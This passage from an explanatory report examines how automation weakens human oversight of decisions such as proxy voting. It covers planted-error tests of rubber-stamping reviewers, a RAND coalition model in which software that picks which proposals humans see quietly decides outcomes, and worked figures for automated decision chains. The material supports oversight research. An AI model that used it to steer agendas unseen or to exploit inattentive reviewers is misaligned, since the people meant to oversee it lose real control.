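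Shared errors can also connect separate chains. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so not all of the rejections were necessarily errors. But asset managers who replaced the same two proxy advisers with similar models might likewise oppose the same directors. According to the article on the Harvard forum, votes are expected to become less predictable as managers bring them in-house, but that will depend on how different their policies and models turn out to be.

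### Testing whether a person is really checking

Suppose software makes the recommendations and a specialist approves them. The simplest measure of her role is how often she overrides the software. Boudreaux suggests tracking this rate over time, along with how long people have to decide and how many kinds of decision the software handles.

A low override rate, however, could mean either that the specialist approves everything or that the software is nearly always right. One way to tell is to plant some recommendations she should reject.

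Take a batch of 200 recommendations, of which 180 are sound and 20 break the manager's own policy:

| Reviewer | Bad ones rejected | Sound ones rejected | Overall override rate | Difference between the two rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 16 of 20 (80%) | 9 of 180 (5%) | 12.5% | 75 points |
| Inattentive | 1 of 20 (5%) | 9 of 180 (5%) | 5% | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 20 of 20 (100%) | 180 of 180 (100%) | 100% | 0 |

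The inattentive reviewer is no more likely to reject a bad recommendation than a sound one, so her decisions don't depend on the quality of the recommendations she is supposed to check. She still overrides the software ten times, which might look like scrutiny in an annual report.

Planting errors takes much less work than waiting for real ones, because if 2% of recommendations are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none. Someone has to remove the planted errors before the votes go out, and the reviewer must not be able to guess when a test is coming. The errors should also resemble ones that the software has made, because an obvious one, such as a vote for a company that doesn't exist, is too easy to catch. Even then, if a test has only 20 planted errors, a reviewer who misses them all could still be catching up to 14% of errors, at the 95% confidence level.

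The test is worth repeating because reviewers may lose the knowledge they need. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI agents change people's incentive to learn. In the model, good decisions need both general knowledge that a community shares and knowledge of the particular situation. A specialist who stops reading company filings may gradually lose both, and a test from her first year in the job would no longer reflect what she knows.

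### Counting who can decide

Planted cases test one person, but Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose measuring whole groups. Their report for RAND, an American research organization, uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups reach decisions.

A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a question if they all agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways for people to lose influence. People can leave decision-making roles, AI systems can join the groups that decide, or AI systems can control which options reach the people who decide.

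Consider a pension fund's voting committee with three members, Ada, Bo and Cy, who decide by majority. Any two of them form a minimal coalition. Now suppose the fund brings in software in various ways:

| Committee | Minimal coalitions that can approve a proposal | Size | Coalitions that include software | Coalitions without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, Bo and Cy | Ada + Bo, Ada + Cy, Bo + Cy | 2 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
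| Model X replaces Cy | Ada + Bo, Ada + X, Bo + X | 2 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| Models X and Y replace Bo and Cy | Ada + X, Ada + Y, X + Y | 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Two copies of X replace Bo and Cy, and always vote alike | X | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| X chooses which proposals Ada, Bo and Cy see | X + Ada + Bo, X + Ada + Cy, X + Bo + Cy | 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

When X replaces Cy, Ada and Bo can still outvote it if they agree. Once software fills two seats, the two models can outvote Ada, and she needs at least one of their votes to win.

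If the two seats hold copies of the same model, X decides everything. Moon and Boudreaux identify this as the formal end state of their model, in which a single minimal coalition decides every choice. The committee's rules would still give three members one vote each. Two different models that usually agreed would produce nearly the same result, so an analyst has to look at how members vote as well as how many seats they have.

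The change in the last row is the easiest to miss. Nothing can pass unless X puts it on the agenda, and the committee members may never find out what X left out. The committee is still entirely human and votes exactly as before, and the minimal coalitions have become larger, which could look like wider participation. The metrics capture X's role only if the analyst counts selecting proposals as part of the decision.

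A single decisive coalition can exist without AI having taken over. For example, a founder with 60% of a holding company's votes is one on any question that a simple majority decides. The size and number of coalitions show how concentrated power is, but we have to look at their members to tell whether humans hold it.

Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, and recommend testing whether an organization could restore human decision-making. The minimum is a weak safeguard unless it comes with a test like the one above. When software needs a director's signature, the two form a coalition under the rules, but the software decides alone if she signs everything.

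They also recommend tracking these coalitions over time, which fits the concern that humans could be disempowered gradually. RAND is developing what Boudreaux calls "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making.

### A five-layer chain before and after automation

Suppose the founder's instructions pass through the directors of H, S and T, then T's executives, then the managers who run its call centres. The rates below are assumed for illustration and apply only to contested decisions.

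Before automation, every layer retains 90% and the layers fail independently, which again leaves about 59 of every 100 decisions intact.

T then replaces the last two layers with software. Each automated layer retains 97% in the better case and 80% in the worse case. The two layers can use different models, which fail independently, or the same model, which fails on the same decisions in both layers. The three boards are unchanged, and they still fail independently of each other and of the software.

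A reviewer may also compare the final decisions with the founder's original instructions. An independent reviewer reverses half of all failures. A reviewer who relies on the same model misses every failure on decisions the model gets wrong and reverses half of the rest.

| Last two layers | No repair | Independent reviewer | Reviewer relies on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 90% each | 59 | 80 | – |
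| Two different models, 97% each | 69 | 84 | – |
| Same model twice, 97% | 71 | 85 | 84 |
| Two different models, 80% each | 47 | 73 | – |
| Same model twice, 80% | 58 | 79 | 69 |

With software that retains 97%, the founder gains influence under each kind of review. But if an independent reviewer brought the figure up to 80 before automation, and the same person then approves whatever the software produces, the figure falls to 69 or 71. Both automated layers follow instructions better than the people they replaced, but the chain as a whole follows them less well because nobody corrects its mistakes any more.

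Overlap between the layers matters with the worse software. If the same model runs in both layers with no review, the chain retains 58 decisions, almost as many as the 59 it retained with people. With two different models of the same quality, it retains only 47. Adding a reviewer who relies on the same model recovers 11 decisions, while adding an independent reviewer recovers 21.

If nothing is known about overlap anywhere in the chain, and nobody repairs failures, the limits are much wider. The original chain could retain from 50% to 90%, the chain with better software from 64% to 90%, and the chain with worse software from 30% to 80%. Because these ranges overlap, knowing the exact retention rate of every layer wouldn't be enough to tell whether automation had helped the founder.

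An account of influence also has to attribute the decisions that don't match her intentions. In the last row without repair, there are about 42 of these. The three boards caused 27 of the mismatches, perhaps because a director preferred something else, and the account can credit those to the people who made the choice. The software alone caused the other 15. Those should be credited to T's executives or the supplier if they set the software a target that produced the results, or left in the unattributed remainder if nobody wanted the results.
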